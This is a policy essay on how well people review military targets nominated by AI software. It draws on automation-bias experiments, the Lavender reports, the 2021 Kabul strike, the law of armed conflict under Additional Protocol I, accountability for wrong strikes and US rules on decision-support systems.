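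Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the young people in the comparison group hardly reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, but the "tested" advisers in the experiment were right no more often than the others. The cadets were trusting the description itself, which is sensible if an independent tester vouches for it but dangerous if it comes from the manufacturer.

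The study also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's, and concludes that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. The true rate of aversion could be much lower. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, the cadets would have received advice in about 519 rounds, almost exactly the 516 in the study. That total must therefore include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it appears to have been counted as averse.

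The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants gave an answer in every round whether or not the AI had raised an alert. This is a serious gap for drone video, where a detector that stops working at dusk produces an empty screen. The study does not indicate how many cadets would have noticed the failure.

### Following a robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. It tested 135 students, and then 423 American adults online, in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial pictures of buildings in about five seconds, each with a mark that meant enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark. Participants had to recall the mark, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The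 robot disagreed in half the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed 58.3 per cent of their judgements and the online adults reversed 67.3 per cent. In those trials, accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent among the students and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent among the adults. The reversal rates combine right and wrong first answers, though people who quote the study sometimes treat every reversal as a right answer abandoned. If 72.1 per cent of the students' first answers were right in these trials too, the results imply that they gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones.

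The participants' deference to the robot was partly reasonable. On average, they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Someone who is unsure and thinks an adviser is more competent has good reason to change her mind. But the participants had no evidence that the robot was more competent, since nobody told them how often it was right, and they followed it even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

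People who had first answered "civilians" were less willing to change their answer than those who had first answered "enemies". This is mildly reassuring, because it means people were harder to persuade to kill than to hold fire.

The most important difference from the West Point study may be that Holbrook's participants could not recheck the evidence. The mark had gone, so they had only an uncertain memory and the robot's assessment, while the cadets could still compare the aircraft's features with a guide. The studies differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that access to the evidence made people more independent, but it is a good reason to keep the original footage one click away.

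Trust also depends on what the machine's advice is about. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), participants received advice on ethical decisions in a military setting from either a robot or a human. Many doubted that a computer could understand morality. One called the system "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. Nobody in the robot group mentioned following the advice blindly, although people who rely too much on a machine may not realise they are doing so. An officer with this attitude might reject a program's advice on whether a strike is justified but accept its report that the yard is empty, even though the justification depends on that report.

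None of these experiments put trained soldiers under fire. Reviewers at a command post may have slept only four hours, fear for troops under attack, and have a superior waiting for an answer. Unlike participants in a twelve-minute survey, they also use the same software for weeks and see some of its mistakes. That experience could make them more careful or less. The effect of stress is also hard to predict, since the crew of the *Vincennes* trusted their machine too little. The experiments show that ordinary people readily make these errors, but the percentages can't be used to predict how often a particular headquarters will make them.

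### Fifty-eight seconds per nomination

Articles on the US Army's plans for a war in Europe often mention 1,500 targets a day. Military Times' *US Army leaders say future European fight could mean 1,500 targets daily* (2026) called the projection "informed by the Russia-Ukraine war". The figure comes from a media round table on 12 February 2026. In Wright's transcript, Brigadier General Steven Carpenter says his command must be able to "develop, maintain custody, and pass" at least 1,500 targets every 24 hours, on top of those in air attack plans that commanders have already approved.

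When a reporter asked where the numbers came from, Carpenter said that the figure of 600 to 1,200 incoming missiles and drones a day reflected what Russia had done in Ukraine. The 1,500 targets were a goal, which he attributed to a desire for "dominance" over an enemy. By October he was describing both estimates as a model based on Ukraine's worst day, according to Fakti.bg's *САЩ ще използват AI за насочване при атаки с дронове и ракети*, which relays a Business Insider interview. Under both explanations 1,500 is a planning figure, and Carpenter did not say how many of those targets a person would review.

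It is still useful for working out how long a review could last. If 1,500 nominations arrive in a day and a person reviews each one once, the time available for each review depends on the number of reviewers. The table assumes 12-hour shifts without breaks.

| Reviewers per day | Total reviewing time | Time for each nomination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 hours | 58 seconds |
| 10 | 120 hours | 4.8 minutes |
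| 13 | 156 hours | 6.2 minutes |
| 42 | 504 hours | 20 minutes |

In 58 seconds a reviewer can open the video and look at the truck, but she can't read the other reports on the farm, find out that the satellite picture is two days old, or wait for another drone. With 4.8 minutes she can do some of this if the network is fast and the files are easy to find.

The real figures would be worse. If the headquarters needs 1,500 correct targets and only 70 per cent of nominations are correct, reviewers must check about 2,140, and two reviewers would have 40 seconds for each. Nominations also arrive in bursts. If ten reviewers work 12-hour shifts, five are on duty at any time. When 150 nominations arrive in an hour of heavy fighting, those five have two minutes for each.

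Carpenter told Business Insider that a person would make the final decision, and that AI should free analysts to concentrate on harder cases, such as sites with both military and civilian uses. For example, if ten reviewers spend two minutes on each of 1,200 easy nominations, they have 16 minutes for each of the other 300. But someone has to separate the easy cases from the hard ones, and if the software does it by confidence score, a farm truck with a high score gets only two minutes of review. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Military Times that AI would reduce soldiers' mental load, because nobody would need to track 600 objects by hand on one screen. Automated tracking does offer that benefit, but reviewers still need time to judge what the objects are.

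### How many wrong nominations get through

If the software makes 100 wrong nominations, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of them lets 20 through, while one who catches 30 per cent lets 70 through. In both cases, the army can truthfully say that a person checked every nomination.

Better software does not always lead to fewer mistakes after human review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The invented figures in the table show how this could cancel an improvement in the software.

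| Per 1,000 nominations | Wrong nominations | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older software, alert reviewer | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Older software, inattentive reviewer | 100 | 30% | 70 |
| Better software, inattentive reviewer | 50 | 30% | 35 |

If the reviewer was alert with the older software but relaxed after the upgrade, the number of mistakes they approved would rise from 20 to 35, even though the new software makes half as many mistakes. A test of the software alone would show only that it makes fewer mistakes.

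A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work separately. If each independently catches 80 per cent of errors, four in every 100 get through. But a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the nomination may check it less carefully. If her catch rate falls to 30 per cent, 14 in every 100 get through.

The share of errors a reviewer catches is not very informative without the share of correct nominations the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects nine nominations in ten, whatever they show, will catch 90 of 100 wrong ones but also discard 810 of 900 right ones. A headquarters needs both figures for its own staff, but it can't get them from ordinary records, which seldom establish what was really there.

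### Hurried checks and a slow mistake

Kraus quotes the Maven user's "Accept. Accept. Accept." from Manson's book. Despite sounding alarming, this may have been harmless if the officer was confirming tanks in an open field, or if accepting an object only put it on a list for others to examine. Kraus does not say what the officer was accepting or how often it was wrong, but he concludes that such use narrows the gap between AI-assisted and fully automated targeting. General Donahue, who commanded the corps, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

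The best-known report of hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for searching databases of suspected fighters in Gaza. It uses records about people, not drone video. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. That check would miss a male relative wrongly marked because he was using a fighter's old phone.

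The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one. It said such systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably incorrect. They argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Their comment is a footnote that relies on a *Washington Post* article, so the question remains open. Logs of how long each review took and what the reviewer opened could settle it.

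If their account is right, the problem would be the error rate that commanders accept. Suppose commanders accept nominations that are right 80 per cent of the time. A reviewer who carefully confirms that each one meets this standard will still approve 20 wrong ones in every 100, and training reviewers to avoid automation bias will not change that.

People also make mistakes without any AI and with plenty of time. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, US personnel watched a white Toyota by drone for about eight hours. They had intelligence that such a car would be used in an attack, and mistook water containers in it for explosives. A US strike killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Kraus notes that Maven played no part.

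Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He also found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though a viewer could easily have missed the child.

A detector might have marked the child in time, which is the strongest part of one Maven veteran's claim that the software would have saved those ten people. But it would not have corrected the main error, the staff's belief that the containers held explosives, because "car", "man" and "container" would all have been accurate labels. A system that had merged the drone video with the warning about a white Toyota might even have made the staff more confident.

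The Kabul strike is a reminder that software should be compared with real analysts, who make mistakes, but it doesn't provide an error rate for either. To make that comparison, an army would have to give the same recordings to analysts with the software and analysts without it, including recordings in which a civilian's behaviour looks suspicious.

### Judging before the machine answers

One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the software's label and score. This is practical at the review stage, where the software can play the clip without a box around the object and prompt her to identify it. It can't work for the original search, which the detector does.

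Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. Committing to a judgement first may help, but it is not enough. Holbrook's own participants did so before they heard the robot, and they still reversed most of the judgements it disputed. Participants in both aircraft studies also committed before they got the advice.

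Comparing the reviewers' answers with the software's produces a record of every disagreement. A headquarters could then make it a rule not to accept either answer automatically, but to send the disputed nomination to a second reviewer who has seen neither, or wait for another drone pass. If reviewers and software disagreed on 10 per cent of 1,500 nominations a day, and each dispute took 20 minutes to resolve, the extra work would take 50 hours a day, or about four more people on 12-hour shifts.

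A reviewer's first judgement may also be influenced by earlier use of the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI on a classification task kept making its characteristic errors after the AI was taken away. Analysts who have spent months with a faulty detector may have learned its errors too, so switching it off or updating it may not restore their judgement at once. A unit can check by having them review old recordings with known answers, without the software.

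### Showing uncertainty

Telling people that a machine can be wrong seems to do little, as Holbrook's experiment with an openly fallible robot showed. It should be more useful to give them a measured figure, such as the 65 per cent from the calibration example, and to warn them if nobody has tested the model in snow. The cadets' response to the word "tested" suggests that officers pay attention to such information and that a false figure would therefore mislead them.

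A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users question and verify the output. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of effort to follow, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A button that plays the video and another that lists the evidence that the truck is not military would therefore be more useful than a paragraph on why it probably is.

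### Planting test errors

A headquarters can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by secretly adding nominations that it knows to be wrong. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between about 71 and 87 per cent. The headquarters should also plant correct nominations, to measure how many the reviewers reject, and clips in which the detector has missed someone, to measure errors of omission.

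The planted items have to resemble the software's real mistakes. If they are all haystacks labelled as tanks, reviewers will soon catch every one but still approve mislabelled farm trucks. The organisers must also ensure that the system removes each item before it can reach a firing unit. None of the experiments described here tested whether planted errors keep reviewers alert, so the main reason to use them is to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A commander who knows that his night shift catches 30 per cent of errors can at least add people or stop relying on that shift's reviews.

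### Limiting the pace

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. The harder rounds gave them less time and also obscured the aircraft more, so the result can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Still, it is consistent with the concern that people rely on advice more when checking is difficult, and a reviewer with 58 seconds and a blurred video faces both problems.

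The direct remedy is to limit nominations to the number that reviewers can handle. If a proper check takes six minutes, one person can do ten an hour, and five people on duty can do 1,200 in 24 hours. Another 300 would have to wait, or the headquarters would need more reviewers. Waiting is risky because a launcher may move or fire in the meantime. A commander may reasonably have launchers checked first and leave parked trucks until morning, but the legal duty to verify a target applies however long the queue is.

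The software can enforce the limit by refusing to send a nomination onwards until the reviewer has opened the video. A minimum time on its own is easier to defeat, since a tired reviewer can leave the clip running and click "accept" once the button becomes active. If unreviewed nominations expire by default, the army will miss targets when it is short of staff, but if they go forward automatically, a shortage will remove the human check at the busiest moment of the battle.

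## Meeting the legal duties of a commander who relies on the system

The duty to verify a target comes from the law of armed conflict. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol doesn't mention software and places its duties on people. A commander who acts on a program's advice therefore owes the same care as one who acts on a scout's report, but may find it harder to know how good the advice is.

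### The duties in an attack

| Duty | Articles | For a truck beside a barn |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguish | 48, 51, 52 | The commander may attack the truck only if it is a military objective, and may never aim at civilians |
| Verify | 57(2)(a)(i) | Those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to check what the truck is |
| Presume civilian status in doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | If it is unclear whether the people loading the truck are civilians, the commander must treat them as civilians |
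| Weigh expected harm | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Even if the truck is military, the commander may not attack if the expected harm to the farmer's family would be excessive for the advantage gained |
| Cancel | 57(2)(b) | If a later drone pass shows vegetables, the attackers must call off the strike |

In the text published by the United Nations, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A tank nearly always meets this definition, but a farm truck does so only if the enemy is using it or intends to. The label "enemy vehicle" is therefore a poor basis for a legal decision. It also fits an enemy ambulance, which has special protection, and Article 57 requires a check for such protection.

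The presumption is narrower for objects than for people. It covers only objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as a house or a school. Lawyers could argue about whether it covers a type of truck that both farmers and soldiers drive, but it covers the people inside either way.

A commander also can't use the weighing of harm to settle doubt about the target. Suppose an officer reasons that a 20 per cent chance of killing two farm workers amounts to 0.4 expected deaths, which is not excessive for a supply truck. On the usual reading of the Protocol, this is a mistake, because the weighing covers only civilians near a military objective. If the truck belongs to the farm, the workers and their truck are themselves the target. The officer has to decide whether the truck is a military objective before weighing the harm to anyone nearby.

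The duty to cancel is not limited to the commander, so a drone crew that sees the vegetables must also act on it. The duty applies once the mistake "becomes apparent". A detector may spot someone entering the yard after the order to attack, but the warning is useless if nobody is watching the screen. An army with such a detector should send its warnings to someone who can stop the strike.

### States outside the treaty

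By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Ukraine, Russia and Britain are among them. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel never signed.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it, binds all states except, in principle, those that consistently objected to a rule while it was forming. The United States accepts that custom requires its forces to distinguish civilians from military targets, take feasible precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians. It applies these rules to its troops through orders, military criminal law and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*.

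The presumption of civilian status is more contested. The United States long denied that customary international law included it. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon can revise the manual again without congressional approval. Britain accepted the treaty's presumption but declared that it applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available. Lawyers could disagree about whether a 20 per cent chance of error amounts to substantial doubt.

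### One symbol, with ten minutes or ten hours

Suppose a map symbol marks a covered truck at another farm as 80 per cent likely to be an enemy vehicle, and testers have found that about 80 in every 100 objects given that figure are enemy vehicles. No treaty sets a percentage at which an attack becomes lawful. The commander has to do what is feasible to check whether the truck is an enemy vehicle, and then decide whether doubt remains.

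Algeria's declaration on joining the Protocol, reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization, interprets "feasible" as what is feasible given the circumstances and the information and means available at the time. Britain's declaration interprets it as what is practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

With ten minutes, the staff can open the video, check the source and time of each report, compare the location with a list of protected sites, and radio the nearest unit. They can't wait for a drone that is 40 minutes away. If the video shows soldiers preparing a missile for launch, the commander has good grounds to attack. If it shows only a covered shape, there is still one chance in five that the truck is civilian, even though the staff have done everything feasible. The law requires only feasible checks, but completing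 them doesn't remove that doubt or entitle the commander to attack, so the commander should normally let the truck go.

The reason for the deadline matters too. The enemy sets the deadline when a launcher is about to fire on a town, but a headquarters that wants to process 1,500 targets by midnight has set its own. A commander would struggle to argue that a longer check was impossible when only that schedule prevented it.

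With ten hours and a free drone, a second look becomes feasible, and the law therefore requires it unless there is a good military reason not to fly. Suppose that an analyst with new footage recognises 90 per cent of enemy vehicles and mistakes 10 per cent of civilian ones for enemy vehicles. For 100 symbols like this one, the results would be:

| | Enemy vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Share of attacks that are wrong |
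|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the symbol alone | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Attack only if the second look confirms it | 72 | 2 | 3% |

The second look spares 18 civilian vehicles but also lets eight enemy vehicles go, at least until a third look. The commander can use the remaining hours to see who loads the truck and where it drives, and could wait to strike until it is on an empty road. But the situation can change in ten hours, so somebody has to look again just before the strike.

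A fixed building on a target list is usually closer to the ten-hour case, even if the strike is rushed. Planners had time to check the site of the school in Minab before the war began.

The law therefore expects more of commanders who have better equipment. If their staff can see the date of every report with one click, they have little excuse for not checking it. The law expects less when there are fewer people to do the checking, at least of the individual commander, who can't consult experts during a battle if they have already been dismissed. In March 2026 Military Times, citing Politico, reported that Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's civilian-casualty assessment team from ten people to one. The state will find it much harder to use the shortage as a defence, because it made the cuts.

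### Who can answer for a wrong strike

Suppose the commander orders a strike on the strength of the 80 per cent symbol. The truck was carrying vegetables, and two workers die.

| Who might answer | On what basis | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| The person who fires | War crime or military offence | For a war crime, intent to attack civilians or, in some courts, recklessness; for some military offences, only negligence |
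| The commander who gives the order | The same, plus failure to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates | The same state of mind, or that the commander knew or had reason to know of the subordinates' crimes and did not act |
| The state | State responsibility, including Article 91 | That its forces broke a rule of international law |
| The supplier | Contract, product liability or fraud | That a defect or false claim caused the harm, and that no legal immunity applies |

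The main obstacle to convicting individuals is proving the required state of mind. Article 85 makes it a grave breach, the most serious class of violation, to attack civilians wilfully and cause death or serious injury. In the *Galić* case, about the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove than recklessness. The United States, Russia and Israel are not members of that court. Ukraine joined in 2025 but excluded war crimes by its own nationals from the court's jurisdiction for seven years.

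Under Article 86, commanders can also be liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. This doctrine is of limited use against software errors because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the analyst and the crew honestly believed the label, they probably committed no crime, and the program is not a subordinate who could commit one. The commander in this example ordered the attack, so a prosecutor would have to focus on what the commander personally knew.

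A claim against the state avoids some of these problems. Article 91 makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, so nobody has to decide whether the analyst or the commander was more at fault. But the claim still requires a breach. If the staff did everything feasible and their mistake was reasonable, the state can argue that it broke no rule. Victims also rarely have a court where they can sue the state.

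In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, without admitting legal liability. Families had also sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed those claims in 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, because American law bars such suits over combat, so it did not need to decide whether the equipment was defective.

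American suppliers may soon have less control over how the military uses their software. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies. It requires contracts to bar vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's framework will become contract terms.

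A supplier that can't refuse a lawful use or switch off its product has a good argument that it shouldn't be held responsible for how a commander used it, but it should still be responsible for what it told the army. If the company promised that a score of 80 meant an 80 per cent chance of a correct identification, and its own tests showed 50 per cent, the army could have a claim against it even if the workers' families did not.

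### What the commander knew

**Knowledge** is usually the hardest state of mind to prove, because a commander misled by a software error tends not to know that the target is civilian. The commander thought the truck was military because the map showed it as military. A prosecutor would need evidence that he had learned otherwise, for example from an analyst who had seen the vegetables.

**Recklessness** means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk, so it can depend on what the screen shows. A commander who sees "80%" beside a symbol knows there is a one-in-five chance of error, while one who sees only a red diamond may not, although the danger to the workers is the same. If the detector is right only 25 per cent of the time in these conditions, as in the Air Force test described earlier, the commander who saw "80%" knowingly accepted a 20 per cent risk of error when the actual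 risk was 75 per cent. Hiding uncertainty can therefore protect the user from prosecution while making mistakes more likely, so armies have a strong reason to require software to show it.

**Negligence** is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. No settled standard exists for how long a reasonable officer would spend reviewing a target nominated by a machine. If everyone at the headquarters spends 58 seconds, an officer who did the same can say that he followed normal practice. Negligence is easier to prove if written orders require the reviewer to open the video and the log records that she didn't. But automation bias makes it harder to blame her, because the army may have trained her to rely on the program and then given her too little time to question it.

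Negligence usually leads to discipline, not a war-crimes trial. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. Military investigators blamed human mistakes, poor procedures and equipment failures. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime, reasoning that the crew had not known the building was a hospital. The case did not involve AI, but users misled by a wrong map symbol would have the same defence.

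### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether a machine can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can't fairly blame a manufacturer or an operator for what a learning machine does if neither could predict or control it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He argued that we can't fairly blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. Since he thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

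Wood and colleagues warn that criticism of one kind of military AI does not always apply to another. Sparrow was not writing about a program that advises a person, and the truck example shows why that matters. In the ten-hour case, the commander saw the 80 per cent figure and had an available drone but didn't send it. There is no responsibility gap because he could have prevented the deaths.

The argument is stronger if the staff made every feasible check, sent the drone, and still attacked the wrong truck because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, as when a careful scout makes an honest mistake. The law has always left some deaths from such mistakes without a culprit. But software adds a problem of scale, because a scout's mistake affects one report, while a fault in a widely used model can cause the same mistake at every headquarters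 that runs it.

Many officers reject the idea of a gap in responsibility. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, told a CSIS panel in March 2026 that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer, Military Times reported. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official also places responsibility for lawful use on the human operator and the chain of command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) cites Australian doctrine that lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has.

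Gibson's principle gives the right answer in the ten-hour case. It is less convincing as a prediction that anyone will face consequences, because the commander's honest belief may defeat a criminal charge. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal, a clause in NSPM-11 makes commanders at every level personally accountable, but it covers censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, not wrong strikes. Blaming the commander can also be unfair. If he made every check but the testers had concealed the detector's winter results, punishing him alone would let the people who caused the error escape.

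Hepworth and colleagues want militaries to move from "meaningful human control" to "meaningful human command". They think control implies micromanaging a machine, whereas a commander could state the purpose, set limits and accept a level of risk, as with human subordinates. That may describe fast operations better, but software can't be held responsible for ignoring a limit, as a lieutenant can. A commander who delegates a task to software therefore has no subordinate to share the blame.

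A third position is that people are responsible, but each for such a small part of the error that nobody can be held to account. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. In the truck case, a labeller may have marked farm trucks as military, a tester skipped the winter trials and an officer set the alert threshold too low. The analyst then spent less than a minute on the video, and the commander did not launch the drone. Each person can blame the others, and any one of these lapses might have been harmless alone.

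This position explains the difficult cases best. After the Kunduz strike, 16 people were disciplined but nobody was tried. The law still holds the state responsible for the combined conduct of its personnel in such cases, and better records could show what each person did. An army can make one officer responsible for the threshold, another for the tests and a third for the final check, and log what each one saw. Even with those records, a state may still not prosecute its officers or pay their victims.

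### Which rules cover decision support

| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Articles 48 to 57 | Binds parties; custom binds others to much of it | Yes, through the people who use it |
| Protocol I, Article 36 | Binds parties | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon as internal policy | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | Memo | Yes |
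| ICRC recommendations | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Voluntary | Yes |
| REAIM declaration (2026) | Voluntary | Yes |

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Software that nominates targets can shape how an army attacks, so on a broad reading it is part of a method of warfare, even though a shared map is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. On a narrow reading, only the missile needs a review. The broad reading makes more sense for a program that ranks targets than for one that sorts reports. A review done before purchase may soon be out of date, because developers keep updating the model.

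Article 36 does not bind the United States, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. How much review a system gets can depend on whether it is classified as a weapon. Under a memorandum on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should finish reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, avoid extensive review, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memorandum doesn't cover systems like Maven, but if the Pentagon treated them the same way, a detector that feeds data to a weapon could get less scrutiny than the weapon.

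The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), draws a similar line by excluding autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It therefore does not cover a standalone program that marks trucks on a map. If the program is part of a weapon system and an operator still selects each target, the system counts as semi-autonomous. It then needs realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but not the approval by senior officials that many autonomous weapons need. If the Pentagon adopted General Donahue's view that Maven is a weapons system, the directive's requirements would apply to Maven.

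The directive also requires less human involvement than officials sometimes claim. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows autonomous weapons, but the official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest published version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the software chain behind an attack as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition and changes to regulation, doctrine and training. Doing so could bring much more decision support under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter wording, because people already use terms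 such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 June, worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

Congress could make some of these rules harder to change. LawAI, a legal research organisation, says drafts of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 include provisions on autonomous weapons policy and AI procurement. The act for 2026 already called for a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and that framework could cover decision-support systems even if they aren't classified as weapons.

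The Pentagon's broader principles do cover decision support, but they are weaker. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of them, said the department had signalled that people should implement the memo, but that it was not a department instruction. Her team surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those ten were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the tenets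 had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

International texts on decision support are voluntary as well. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, recommends that such software support human judgement on the use of force without replacing it. For the truck, this means giving the commander's staff the time, training and information to question the 80 per cent. The resolutions on military AI that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and December 2025 affirm that international law applies to such systems. Their scope extends beyond autonomous weapons to decision support, but they create no new duties for a commander. Hepworth and colleagues note that a separate UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but its mandate does not cover software used only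 for advice.

REAIM, a series of government summits on responsible military AI, produced its latest declaration in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. It affirms human responsibility and encourages clear chains of command, testing and training. Thirty-five of the 85 countries that attended endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

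## Finding out why a strike went wrong: Minab and Somalia

An army can correct a failure only if it knows which step failed. Suppose the commander had struck the truck beside the barn and killed the two people loading vegetables. The picture may have been too blurred to use, or the detector may have mislabelled a clear one. The map may have shown an old report as new. The reviewer may have clicked too fast, or the commander may have set a deadline that left no time for a second pass. The wreckage would look the same in every case, so an investigator would have to work from records.

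### The records an investigator needs

| Record | What the investigator checks | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original footage, with the drone's position and camera angle | Whether a trained person can tell what the truck is, and whether landmarks match the map | Sensor |
| A saved copy of the model, with its version and threshold | Whether it gives the same label again | Model |
| The screen as staff saw it, including scores | Whether they saw "0.81" or only a red diamond | Display or human |
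| Source and date of each merged item | Whether three reports were really one, and how old each was | Data |
| Who reviewed the nomination, what they opened and for how long | Whether anyone played the video | Human |
| Warnings dismissed and objections overruled, with names and reasons | Whether someone had raised the right doubt | Human or command |
| Orders on deadlines and the required certainty | Whether a proper check was possible | Command |

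A good first step is to mix the footage with clips of other trucks and show it to analysts who don't know what happened. If most of them can't tell what the truck is, the video was too poor to support an attack. If most of them recognise a farm truck, the detector was wrong and the reviewer should have noticed. Analysts who know that two farm workers died will find the vegetables obvious, so their opinion is much less useful.

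The saved copy matters because developers may update a model several times in a week. An investigator who tests the current version may find that it labels the truck correctly, and wrongly conclude that the reviewer misread the screen.

Limited storage is a weak reason for not keeping footage. An hour of video at five megabits a second takes up 2.25 gigabytes. If each of Ukraine's 50,000 monthly streams lasts an hour, a month of footage takes up about 112 terabytes, which fits on six large hard drives.

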